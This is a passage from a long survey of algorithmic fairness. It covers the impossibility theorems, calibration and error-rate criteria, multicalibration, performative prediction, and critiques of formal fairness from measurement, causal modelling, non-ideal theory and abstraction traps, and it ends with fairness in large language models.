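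4t/g − 4t²/g²

With base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points, the share of pairs is 75%, but half of those pairs belong to tools that do no better than guessing. Bell and colleagues found no such formula for combinations that include the positive predictive value, so they counted the possibilities by computer. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many wherever base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the most where both rates were near 50%.

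They then used five real data sets, on Ukrainian exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American households, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for a list of people, 30% of them false positives, on which all three measures were nearly equal across groups. It found at least one such list in 29 of the 32 cases. The size of the base-rate gap did not by itself determine whether the program found one. When the outcome was a long journey to work, the groups' rates differed by about 21 percentage points, yet lists covering from 5% to 55% of the people passed. For the Ukrainian German exam, the rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points and no list passed, apparently because the outcome was rare.

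However, the program was given the outcomes in advance, so it showed only that a fair list exists. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on people's features could find one.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easier to meet for tools that flag few people. Take 1,000 people in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20% as before, and suppose that a tool flags 15% of the people with the outcome and that 75% of its flags are correct. In group A it makes 75 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 5%. In group B it makes 30 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 1.25%. The gap is under 4 points, so the tool passes, yet people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which would matter if a flag meant jail.

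Another worry is that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured this trade-off in four programmes with too few places for everyone in need. The tasks were to choose people for mental health outreach after jail in Johnson County, Kansas, buildings for safety inspections in San José, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and, in a programme simulated with public data, classroom appeals likely to go unfunded on an American crowdfunding site. The researchers wanted equal recall, which means reaching the same share of those in need in every group and is equivalent to equalising false negative rates. They ranked people by score within each group and set a separate cutoff for each, so that recall matched and the total number of places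 stayed fixed. They set the cutoffs on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

In the Kansas programme, which had 500 places, the unadjusted models had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people. Separate cutoffs brought recall for the two groups close to parity. Across all four tasks, the share of places that went to people in need changed by no more than one percentage point.

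This is good evidence about programmes that distribute help, but it does not test the theorems, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only one error rate. They suspect that doing so reduced accuracy very little because places were scarce. When a programme takes only the highest scores, people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to need help as people just above it, so moving places between groups barely changes how many go to people who need them. A lender who approves most applicants may lose more by equalising error rates, and equal opportunity noticeably reduced profit in the credit data of Hardt and colleagues.

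Requiring calibration limits the options further. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can generally satisfy only one equalized-odds-style condition, such as equal average scores across groups for people without the outcome, or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Meeting even that one condition can require making the scores worse for one group.

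Suppose calibrated scores for people with the outcome average 0.85 in group A and 0.7 in group B. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, calibration fixes the averages for people without the outcome at 0.15 and 0.075. To equalise these at 0.15, an engineer can pick 60% of group B at random and replace their scores with the group's base rate, 0.2. The scores stay calibrated, but the average for people in group B with the outcome falls to 0.4, which widens the gap between the groups for people with the outcome from 0.15 to 0.45. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the original scores are the best available, no other calibrated method has lower error. They call the result unsettling, since few people would accept a court or hospital that discarded information about them at random.

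Sometimes even the lottery cannot equalize one error rate. If group A's average score for people without the outcome were 0.3, group B could not match it, because scores that carry no information would average 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues found that matching the false-positive side for Black defendants in COMPAS would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than scores with no information. In an income data set, they could meet the single condition, but doing so widened the gap in the other error. The drawback was small only in a heart disease data set. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates in most cases, and collecting better data on the group with the less accurate scores.

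Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets this condition, and it is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. Raghavan describes a classifier that passes some cases to a human. If the remaining cases have equal base rates, the classifier can satisfy all the criteria on them, but the criteria conflict again in the combined decisions of human and machine.

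Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, go further and argue that engineers should pursue inconsistent metrics together. In their view, each metric expresses what some group of people means by fairness, so dropping one for the sake of consistency excludes that group's view. They also argue that fairness has no single essence, so several partial measures preserve more of the concept than one can. On the practical side, they argue that a model trained on one target learns to exploit quirks of that target, while conflicting targets prevent this. They propose that developers set a tolerance for each metric and document whose values it reflects.

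The argument about values, the strongest of these, gives a reason to report all the metrics even when no model can satisfy them all. The practical argument has weaker support, since much of the evidence comes from tasks such as image recognition and not from conflicts among fairness criteria. Dai and Xiao also rely on Bell and colleagues, whose study they describe as covering 18 data sets instead of five. Allowing a tolerance does not remove the need to rank values. A regulator who allows a 2-point gap in predictive value and a 10-point gap in false positive rates has decided which gap matters more.

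### Deciding which criteria matter

Rejecting some of the conflicting criteria on principle avoids the dilemma. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that none of the standard criteria is necessary for fairness, except possibly calibration. Hedden describes a prediction procedure that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

Everyone in a population receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. One procedure uses each coin's label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use room membership, and no other procedure can be expected to predict as well.

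Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, each room gets 10 heads from 20 coins, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
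| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The procedure in Hedden's example violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria he considers, including demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions. It satisfies only calibration within groups. If the procedure is perfectly fair, none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness.

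Scores that equal the true chances are always calibrated, so calibration could not have failed in this example, and the example does not support it. Hedden defends calibration separately, with the familiar argument that a score should be equally strong evidence about members of every group, and does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness. Long (2020) likewise argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*.

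Hedden concedes that the rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect their coins. One counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is *always* necessary. But a critic can still claim that equal error rates are necessary when society treats the groups differently and the predictions guide decisions about them. The coin example does not refute this narrower claim. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a similar reply, which concludes that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use and that the rejected criteria might be necessary for some of them.

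The random assignment raises a further difficulty, because chance can easily give a room of 20 people a lopsided mix of coins but would almost never do so with 20,000. The two larger rooms would have nearly the same error rates. A large and lasting difference between real groups therefore has a cause other than chance, which may be an injustice. Hedden can accept this, since the argument is about whether the *prediction* is unfair, not whether society or the decision is. Hedden suggests that the remedy may then be criminal justice reform, changes to the tax code, or different cutoffs for different groups. This leaves ProPublica's complaint largely intact, because it was about what happened to defendants.

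Error rates vary in Hedden's rooms because room A has mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the same point about real risk scores, which they call infra-marginality. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%. One group has 100 people at 20% risk and 50 at 60%. On average, 100 of them would not reoffend, and the court detains 20 of those, a false positive rate of 20%. If the number at 60% risk rises to 150, then 140 would not reoffend and the court detains 60 of those, a rate of 43%. The court applies the same rule in both cases, so it treats people with the same risk the same way.

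Error rates thus depend on a group's whole risk distribution, including people far from the cutoff. To equalise them across groups with different distributions, the court would generally have to detain some people while releasing others of higher risk. In a talk abstract printed in the notice *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warned that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather weigh the costs and benefits of decisions directly and treat people of similar risk alike.

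Their argument is convincing when the risk estimates are good, but the distribution of those estimates also depends on how much information the tool has. A tool with little information about a group will give most of its members scores near the group's average, and errors will fall on them more or less at random. An error-rate gap may then reflect someone's failure to pay for better data, which Hardt and colleagues wanted their criterion to discourage.

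*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) defends error-rate comparisons on different grounds. Hellman argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness is mostly about what the judge does. Hedden's partial answer is that beliefs can wrong people too, as when someone at a club assumes that a Black guest is a member of staff. But Hellman's distinction explains why a court could have a perfectly calibrated tool and still treat people unfairly.

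Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The ratio will be high for a court that would rather detain ten harmless people than release one dangerous person, and low for a court with the opposite priorities. If the ratio differs between groups, the system may therefore be giving false positives less weight for one of them. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

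The ratio is an unreliable guide to priorities, though. In Hedden's example it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though both rooms have the same cutoff. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, not as the unfairness itself. Hedden also allows that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less about the statistics than about whether fairness is a property of predictions or of actions.

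Both would welcome more accurate tools. Hellman suggests using race to decide which other features count. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, the tool could use it only for white defendants. Developers often assume that American law forbids this, but Hellman argues that the law is less of an obstacle than they think.

### Modelling more of the setting

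Calibration has a weakness that its defenders acknowledge. Suppose Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, but Black residents live mostly in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A lender could score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and payment records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 paper that such scores would be calibrated by race but would shut out creditworthy Black applicants.

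Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, closed much of this gap by asking for calibration in a very large collection of overlapping groups, not only in a few protected ones:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in group C) ≈ s, for every score s and every group C in the collection

The collection might contain every group that a short rule can pick out, such as women under 30 with steady incomes. Checking all of these groups is a stronger test than checking race and sex separately. Suppose 400 people have a score of 0.5, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The outcome occurs for 60% of the Black women and white men, and for 40% of the Black men and white women. The rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so the score passes both checks, but it is off by ten percentage points for all four subgroups.

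An algorithm can repair such scores by repeatedly searching the collection for a group whose outcome rate differs noticeably from its score and moving that score to the true rate. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by the square of the gap times the share of people affected. The error cannot fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. Fairness and accuracy improve together here, but searching a rich collection can be slow, and small groups require a lot of data.

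Multicalibration addresses the objection that broad categories hide the people at their intersections. It also stops the lender from ignoring income, as long as the collection includes groups defined by income. It does not equalize error rates, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any two groups in the collection whose base rates differ. It also cannot correct an outcome variable that reflects whom the police arrest instead of who offends.

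All these criteria judge a decision at the moment someone makes it. Critics of formal fairness, who later catalogued what such models leave out as "abstraction traps", wanted to know what happens to people afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of one step of that process. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is r, a loan changes the score on average by

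75r − 150(1 − r)

A borrower's average change in points is positive only if r, the chance of repaying, is above two thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' example made money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A fairness criterion that led this lender to approve people between 67% and 82% would help them on average. If it pushed the cutoff below 67%, the loans to people under that level would hurt them on average.

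Liu and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the group's distribution of scores. Both can do harm where a lender who only maximised profit would not. Measurement error can strengthen the case for both criteria, because a lender who underestimates a group's creditworthiness will mistake some good loans for risky ones. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness methods in production systems, cites this work as one reason for a baseline analysis that makes explicit the benefits and burdens of decisions and who they fall on.

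The model addresses the objection that equal treatment now may cause harm later. However, it covers only one round of lending and measures borrowers' welfare only by their credit scores. A 150-point drop doesn't capture all the harm to a family that loses its home.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for a setting in which the feedback between a model and its data is continuous. They drop the assumption that a model's data stay the same once people start to use it. In their notation, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best possible fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would not change it.

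For a simple case, suppose a bank charges more interest when it forecasts more defaults, and higher interest causes defaults:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × forecast

If the bank forecasts that 10% of borrowers will default, 15% do. It retrains and forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. The forecasts converge to 20% and stay there, because 20% of borrowers then default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the training loss penalises a poor fit. If the data respond more strongly, the forecasts may never settle.

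A stable forecast can have a higher error than an unstable one. At the stable forecast of 20%, the mean squared error is 0.16. If the bank forecast 0%, only 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10. The 0% forecast understates the default rate, but its error is lower because it makes the borrowers easier to predict. It would also halve the number of defaults.

Now suppose a second group has enough savings that higher interest causes no defaults, so its default rate stays at 10%. The bank's forecasts are calibrated for both groups, at 20% and 10%, and the base rates differ. The impossibility theorems treat that difference as given, but here the bank's pricing created it. Performative prediction thus formalizes one of the main sociological objections, that prediction tools help produce the facts they appear to record. But the analyst has to know how borrowers respond to prices,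 and cannot learn this from forecasts and defaults recorded under one fixed policy. Finding out requires an experiment, a change in policy or a close look at how the bank and its customers behave.

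## Objections to defining fairness mathematically

Multicalibration and performative prediction extend the formal approach to fairness, but many critics doubt the approach itself. They make at least four objections: the records may measure the wrong thing, race and sex may not work as variables, distance from an ideal may be a poor guide to action, and a model may leave out whatever determines how people fare. Writers often conflate these objections and add the impossibility theorems as a further reason for doubt, although each objection supports a different conclusion and has a different reply.

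### Rearrest as a measure of crime

Nobody can directly observe a defendant's risk of reoffending or a patient's need for care. Social scientists call such things constructs and infer them from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to treat the measurement as if it were the construct, and that much of the unfairness people blame on algorithms comes from the mismatch between the two. They want developers to assess construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the intended construct.

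COMPAS scores, for example, predict rearrest, which includes wrongful arrests and leaves out undetected crimes.

1. Most fairness criteria compare a tool's output with a recorded outcome.
2. The record can misstate the outcome that people care about, and misstate it more for one group than for another.
3. A tool can therefore satisfy the criteria and still treat the groups unequally with respect to that outcome.

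Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 180 of them in group A but only 90 in group B. A tool that perfectly predicts arrest flags exactly those people. It makes no errors when judged against arrests, so it satisfies calibration, equalized odds and predictive parity. But it misses 40% of the people who reoffend in group A and 70% in group B. The tool does fail demographic parity, since it flags 18% of group A and 9% of group B, but its vendor would reply that the base rates differ, which is true in the arrest records.

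Comparing COMPAS with its competitors would not expose the problem either. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores probably correlate with those from other tools that use arrests in the same way.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) applies the objection to accuracy, which usually means agreement with the recorded labels. If lenders once refused qualified Black applicants and the data list those applicants as likely defaulters, a model that approves similar applicants will look inaccurate. Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to fairness may therefore be disagreement with biased labels.

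The best reply is that this objection applies to bad measures, and better measurement can answer it. Jacobs and Wallach largely agree. They treat validity as a matter of degree and describe ways to test it, such as checking a measurement against related facts that were not used to produce it. Their example is a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predictions with patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs, because Black patients had less access to care, which lowered spending on them when they were equally ill. About 18% of the patients the tool selected were Black. According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, correcting the bias would raise that share to 46.5%.

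This reply depends on having independent evidence. Hospitals have other information about how ill their patients are, but courts have no second record of who committed undetected crimes, so the objection mostly stands for courts' risk scores.

Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. On their account, the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about values, and putting it into mathematics made it harder for defendants to take part. The formulas did show exactly what the two sides disagreed about, as their supporters can reply, but this does not help a defendant who cannot read them.

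### Race and sex as variables

Every group criterion needs data on race, sex or some other attribute. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined the use of racial categories in 60 full-length fairness papers that mention race, all from the first three years of the FAccT conference (2018 to 2020). Of these, 24 used no formal racial categories and 12 left the groups abstract, so that any group could stand in for a racial one. The other 24 used 14 different schemes. The most common, in 11 papers, contrasted Black and white people. Only three papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people, and each did it differently. Just 13 of the 60 gave any reason for their choice of categories. One person coded the papers, though most of these counts leave little room for interpretation, and Abdu and colleagues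 do not claim that the sample represents the whole field.

The choice of racial categories can decide the result of an audit. Suppose that, among people who do not have the predicted outcome, a tool wrongly flags 10% of white people, 20 of 100 Black people, and 10 of 200 Asian people. An auditor who compares white with non-white people will find equal false positive rates, because the tool flags 30 of the 300 non-white people, or 10%. If the auditor compares Black with white people instead, the rate for Black people is twice as high.

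*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compared face-image datasets and found that racial categories with equivalent names differed substantially in whom they covered. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects that treating race as a variable with a few interchangeable values hides the particular oppression each group has faced. Dropping the variable does not solve the problem, because a system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, as *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) points out. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes a framework for documenting which categories developers chose and how they assigned people to them.

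*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to how causal models represent a group, including in counterfactual fairness. Documentation would not resolve this objection. The paper uses the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the standard causal diagram, an arrow from sex to admission represents discrimination, while another path runs from sex through choice of department to admission. To isolate discrimination, the analyst holds the department fixed and switches the applicant's sex.

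This procedure assumes modularity, which means that an analyst can change one variable, or cut one arrow, and leave the rest of the model as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example from religion to explain why this may fail. Going to Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or effect of it in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. If all Catholics gave up Mass for Saturday services at a temple, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what it means in our society to be a man or a woman.

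1. A causal criterion makes sense only if sex can vary independently of the other variables in the model.
2. Some of those variables, such as the careers that people consider suitable for women, are part of what sex means as a social status.
3. An analyst who switches sex and holds them fixed is therefore studying something that does not exist, sex without its social meaning.

They support the second premise by imagining an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and into the humanities, earlobes would start to matter morally. People worry about the direct arrow only because of the patterns that the diagram shows as separate effects of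 sex.

The argument applies mainly to causal criteria. An auditor can calculate false positive rates for men and women without imagining anyone as a different sex, so the only problem for equalized odds is how to define the categories.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply. It accepts that race cannot vary independently of the things that make it up, but denies that this rules out causal claims.

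Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model with "red" and "crimson" as separate variables would violate modularity, because nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. But an analyst can build one model with exact shades and another with broad colours, and link them with an explicit mapping. The broad model is sound if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue affects the pecking in the same way. Race would likewise belong in a higher-level model, and names, appearance, ancestry and schooling in a lower-level one.

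They apply the idea to an experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. On their account, changing the name counts as changing the applicant's race if the mapping is right and other ways of changing race would have had about the same effect. That condition is hard to meet, because an employer may read "Howard University", a historically Black institution, differently on Greg's résumé than on Jamal's. Mossé and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which attributes belong in the mapping takes moral judgement as well as evidence. Their reply preserves a role for causal models, but it means that such a model cannot identify discrimination without a prior view of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept much of this, since they too want to keep formal models and propose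 diagrams of what makes up a social category.

### Distance from a perfectly just world

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) takes its objection from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice, look for its causes and ask who should do what about it. Fazelpour and Lipton see most work on fairness criteria as small-scale ideal theory. A researcher imagines a fair world in which some quantity is equal across groups, measures the gap, and adjusts an algorithm to shrink it.

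1. A parity criterion measures how far a set of decisions is from an ideal pattern.
2. Gaps of the same size can have different causes, and closing a gap may help or harm people depending on the cause.
3. The size of a gap therefore does not tell a decision-maker what to do, or whether the responsibility is theirs.

Demographic parity compares only rates, so it treats disparities with different causes alike. In American higher education, for instance, white students' representation differs from that of East Asian students and from that of Black students, and both differences violate demographic parity. The gap between white and Black students arose largely because of discrimination against Black Americans, while the gap between white and East Asian students arose despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans.

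Closing a gap without regard to its cause can also backfire. Lipton and two co-authors had earlier studied algorithms that must select men and women at equal rates without using gender directly. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such an algorithm favoured applicants with interests more common among women, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those with interests more common among men, such as machine learning. It reached overall parity by penalising women in the subfields with the fewest women.

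Parity criteria also miss wrongs that don't depend on how other people are treated. A judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case, satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. The prisoners can still complain that the judge ignored their right to a proper hearing.

A defender can reply that nobody can recognise an injustice without some idea of what would be better. Fazelpour and Lipton accept this. They would treat ideals as hypotheses to revise when a remedy fails, and they call many of the metrics "useful diagnostics". Formal researchers have also begun to study causes and consequences, as in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, which Fazelpour and Lipton cite with approval. The objection is therefore strongest against treating parity as a target or a certificate, as companies have done. The hiring platform Pymetrics, for example, described its system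 as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone.

### Five traps in a pretrial risk score

Computer scientists routinely describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction goes wrong when applied to fairness.

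1. Fairness is a property of a whole social process, such as the one by which a court detains or releases people.
2. A formal criterion covers only a model's inputs, outputs and recorded outcomes.
3. Other parts of the process can make it unfair without changing anything the criterion covers.
4. Satisfying the criterion therefore does not show that the process is fair.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five abstraction traps. A county might buy a score that predicts which defendants will miss their court dates, and the vendor would guarantee equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

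The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that should be fair. In this county, a judge sees the score and then decides. Suppose the tool flags 20% of the defendants in each group who would have come to court, and judges detain only flagged defendants. If judges overrule the flag for half of these flagged white defendants but only a quarter of the Black ones, they detain 10% of the white defendants who would have come to court and 15% of the Black ones, so the vendor's guarantee holds for the score but not for the detentions.

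If the vendor built the tool from code for screening job applicants, the county may also have fallen into the portability trap, the failure to see that a solution designed for one setting may mislead or do harm in another. A court that wrongly flags a defendant may put that person in jail, which is far worse than an employer wasting an interview on a weak candidate. Even moving a tool from one court to another can cause problems, because local concerns about fairness differ.

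The formalism trap is the failure of mathematical definitions to account for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting criteria, and that perhaps no criterion captures fairness, because fairness also concerns procedure and context and remains open to political dispute. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. Defendants in the imaginary county might have no way to challenge a mistake in the data behind their scores, and no error rate would reveal this.

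Once the score is in use, people adapt to it. The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. Judges may defer to the score, or resist it as an intrusion on their work. Defendants who fill in a questionnaire may learn not to admit how many of their friends have been arrested, so the answers no longer mean what they did when the vendor built the tool. The court may also come to care more about the risk it can quantify than about its other aims.

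Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. If the county wants to jail fewer people before trial, it could adopt a presumption of release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, which would make a score much less necessary.

One reply is that every model leaves something out, so pointing to an omission proves little. The critic has to show that the omitted factor changes the conclusion, as the judges' decisions do in the example. But a critic who can show this can often add the factor to the model. The county could compare detention rates instead of flag rates, for example, and Perdomo and colleagues modeled one kind of ripple effect mathematically. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend including at least one social element in the model along with the technical ones, and they deny that avoiding the formalism trap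 requires giving up mathematics.

The reply works best against the framing and ripple effect traps. It makes the portability trap harder to avoid, since a model that includes one court's judges will fit another court less well. It does not work against solutionism, because a larger model of the score's effects still assumes there will be a score. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest considering the traps in reverse order and asking first whether to build anything. Ben Green and Arvind Narayanan have made similar institutional proposals. Later writers have applied the traps to AI safety.

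### If the criteria were compatible

The four objections would lose little of their force if all the formal criteria could hold at once.

| Objection | What would fall away | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The choice between rival ideas of fairness that have formulas | Errors in the records, and ideas of fairness that have no formula |
| Social categories | Nothing | The whole objection |
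| Idealisation | The choice of which gap to close at the expense of others | Questions about causes, responsibility and wrongs that involve no comparison |
| Abstraction | Half of the formalism trap | The other half, and the other four traps |

In the arrest example, the tool predicted arrests perfectly, so it satisfied calibration, equalized odds and predictive parity, which only made the problem harder to notice. Mossé and colleagues note that causal criteria hold some promise of escaping the theorems, but the objection about social categories applies to those criteria too.

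Fazelpour and Lipton make the most use of the theorems, reading them as confirmation that we do not live in an ideal world. A lender or a court controls only its own predictions and cannot by itself immediately end disparities that a whole society produced. Anyone who starts from an ideal therefore also needs a basis for deciding which gaps matter most. Their other points do not depend on the theorems. For example, closing every gap at once could still have penalised the women who applied to study machine learning. Cooper and Abrams find the theorems unsurprising because people outside mathematics already accept that different ideas of fairness suit different contexts.

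The fairness criteria would still conflict even if the records were flawless and the categories well chosen. Accepting approximate equality, or rejecting all but one criterion, is a response to the impossibility theorems but does not answer the critics' objections.

### General-purpose language models

The criteria all assume a tool with a particular job, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no single job. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that the standard criteria either do not extend to LLMs or are infeasible in practice. Despite the title, they do not offer an impossibility theorem. They say that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might get around the difficulties.

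Fairness through unawareness fails because ordinary text is full of clues about people. LLMs can guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Deleting the clues also removes useful information from the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", the reader can't work out that she probably went to Brazil.

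Group criteria need a defined population, which a model used worldwide for countless purposes does not have. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity suited to every use, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model of every task. Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing all information about sex from a model would make it worse at medicine.

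Some fairness criteria for search engines focus on the people who produce content, requiring that websites receive a fair share of attention. If a chatbot draws on several websites to explain how to roast coffee beans but sends no visitors to any of them, the websites have no attention to share.

Developers also combine models, and the combined system may be unfair even if each model is fair. Suppose one model shortlists half of each group, a second model separately approves half of each group, and an employer hires only people who pass both. If the two models pick the same people in group A but opposite halves of group B, the employer hires half of group A and nobody from group B, although each model satisfies demographic parity.

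These arguments are convincing against certifying an LLM as fair for every use, but much weaker against testing it in one use. An employer that screens applications with an LLM has a population, a decision and eventually an outcome, so it can calculate error rates as it would for any other tool. Anthis and colleagues also go too far when they write that several group fairness criteria cannot be met at the same time in the real world "even to an approximation", since Bell and colleagues found cases in which three such criteria were nearly met.

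Anthis and colleagues make three proposals. Developers should take more responsibility, in particular by telling outside researchers how people use their models and how the models respond. Evaluators should study specific uses and the harms that occur in them, instead of relying on artificial tests, such as checking whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical occupations. And because no team could study every use by hand, researchers should develop AI systems that help with evaluation, for example by simulating users or grading responses, with continuing input from the people affected.

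They acknowledge that the last proposal risks "bias all the way down", since the grading system may share the faults of the model it grades. The proposal also raises the question Jacobs and Wallach asked about arrests, which is whether a measure captures what its users think it does. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) addresses that question for AI agents by applying construct validity to automated evaluations in which problems at one stage can compound at the next.

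## Judging the institution instead of the algorithm

The abstraction traps describe what a fairness criterion leaves out, but they give a court little help in deciding what to do instead. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) proposes a method for making that decision. He makes the bold claim that it lets reformers escape the conflict between fairness criteria by looking beyond the algorithm to the institution around it.

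### Formal and substantive fairness

Green borrows his central distinction, between formal and substantive equality, from legal and political philosophy. Formal equality requires that people who are alike at the moment of a decision receive the same treatment. Substantive equality concerns whether a decision reinforces social hierarchies, which are lasting arrangements that rank some groups below others. A college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but it may still perpetuate racial inequality if Black applicants had worse schooling.

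Green classes most work on fairness criteria as formal because it examines one decision point and takes what comes before and after as given. To show what this misses, he imagines a risk score that is never wrong, which would satisfy calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds at once. If 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 200 of the 1,000 in another would reoffend, a court that followed the score would detain exactly those people. Green thinks the gap in offending between Black and white Americans is partly real, not just an artefact of arrest records, and that past and present discrimination produced it. A court using the perfect score would then punish Black communities for conditions they did not create, even though the score passes all three tests.

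This refutes the view that equal error rates are enough for justice, but is compatible with Hedden's view, which allows that a prediction can be fair even when the society, or a court's decision based on that prediction, is unfair.

Green's way out of the impossibility result has four steps.

1. The criteria conflict only when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.
2. The conflict matters because an institution harms the people who get an unfavourable prediction.
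3. Public policy helps to produce both the difference in base rates and the harm, so policy can reduce them.
4. A reformer who works on either one does not have to sacrifice one criterion to another.

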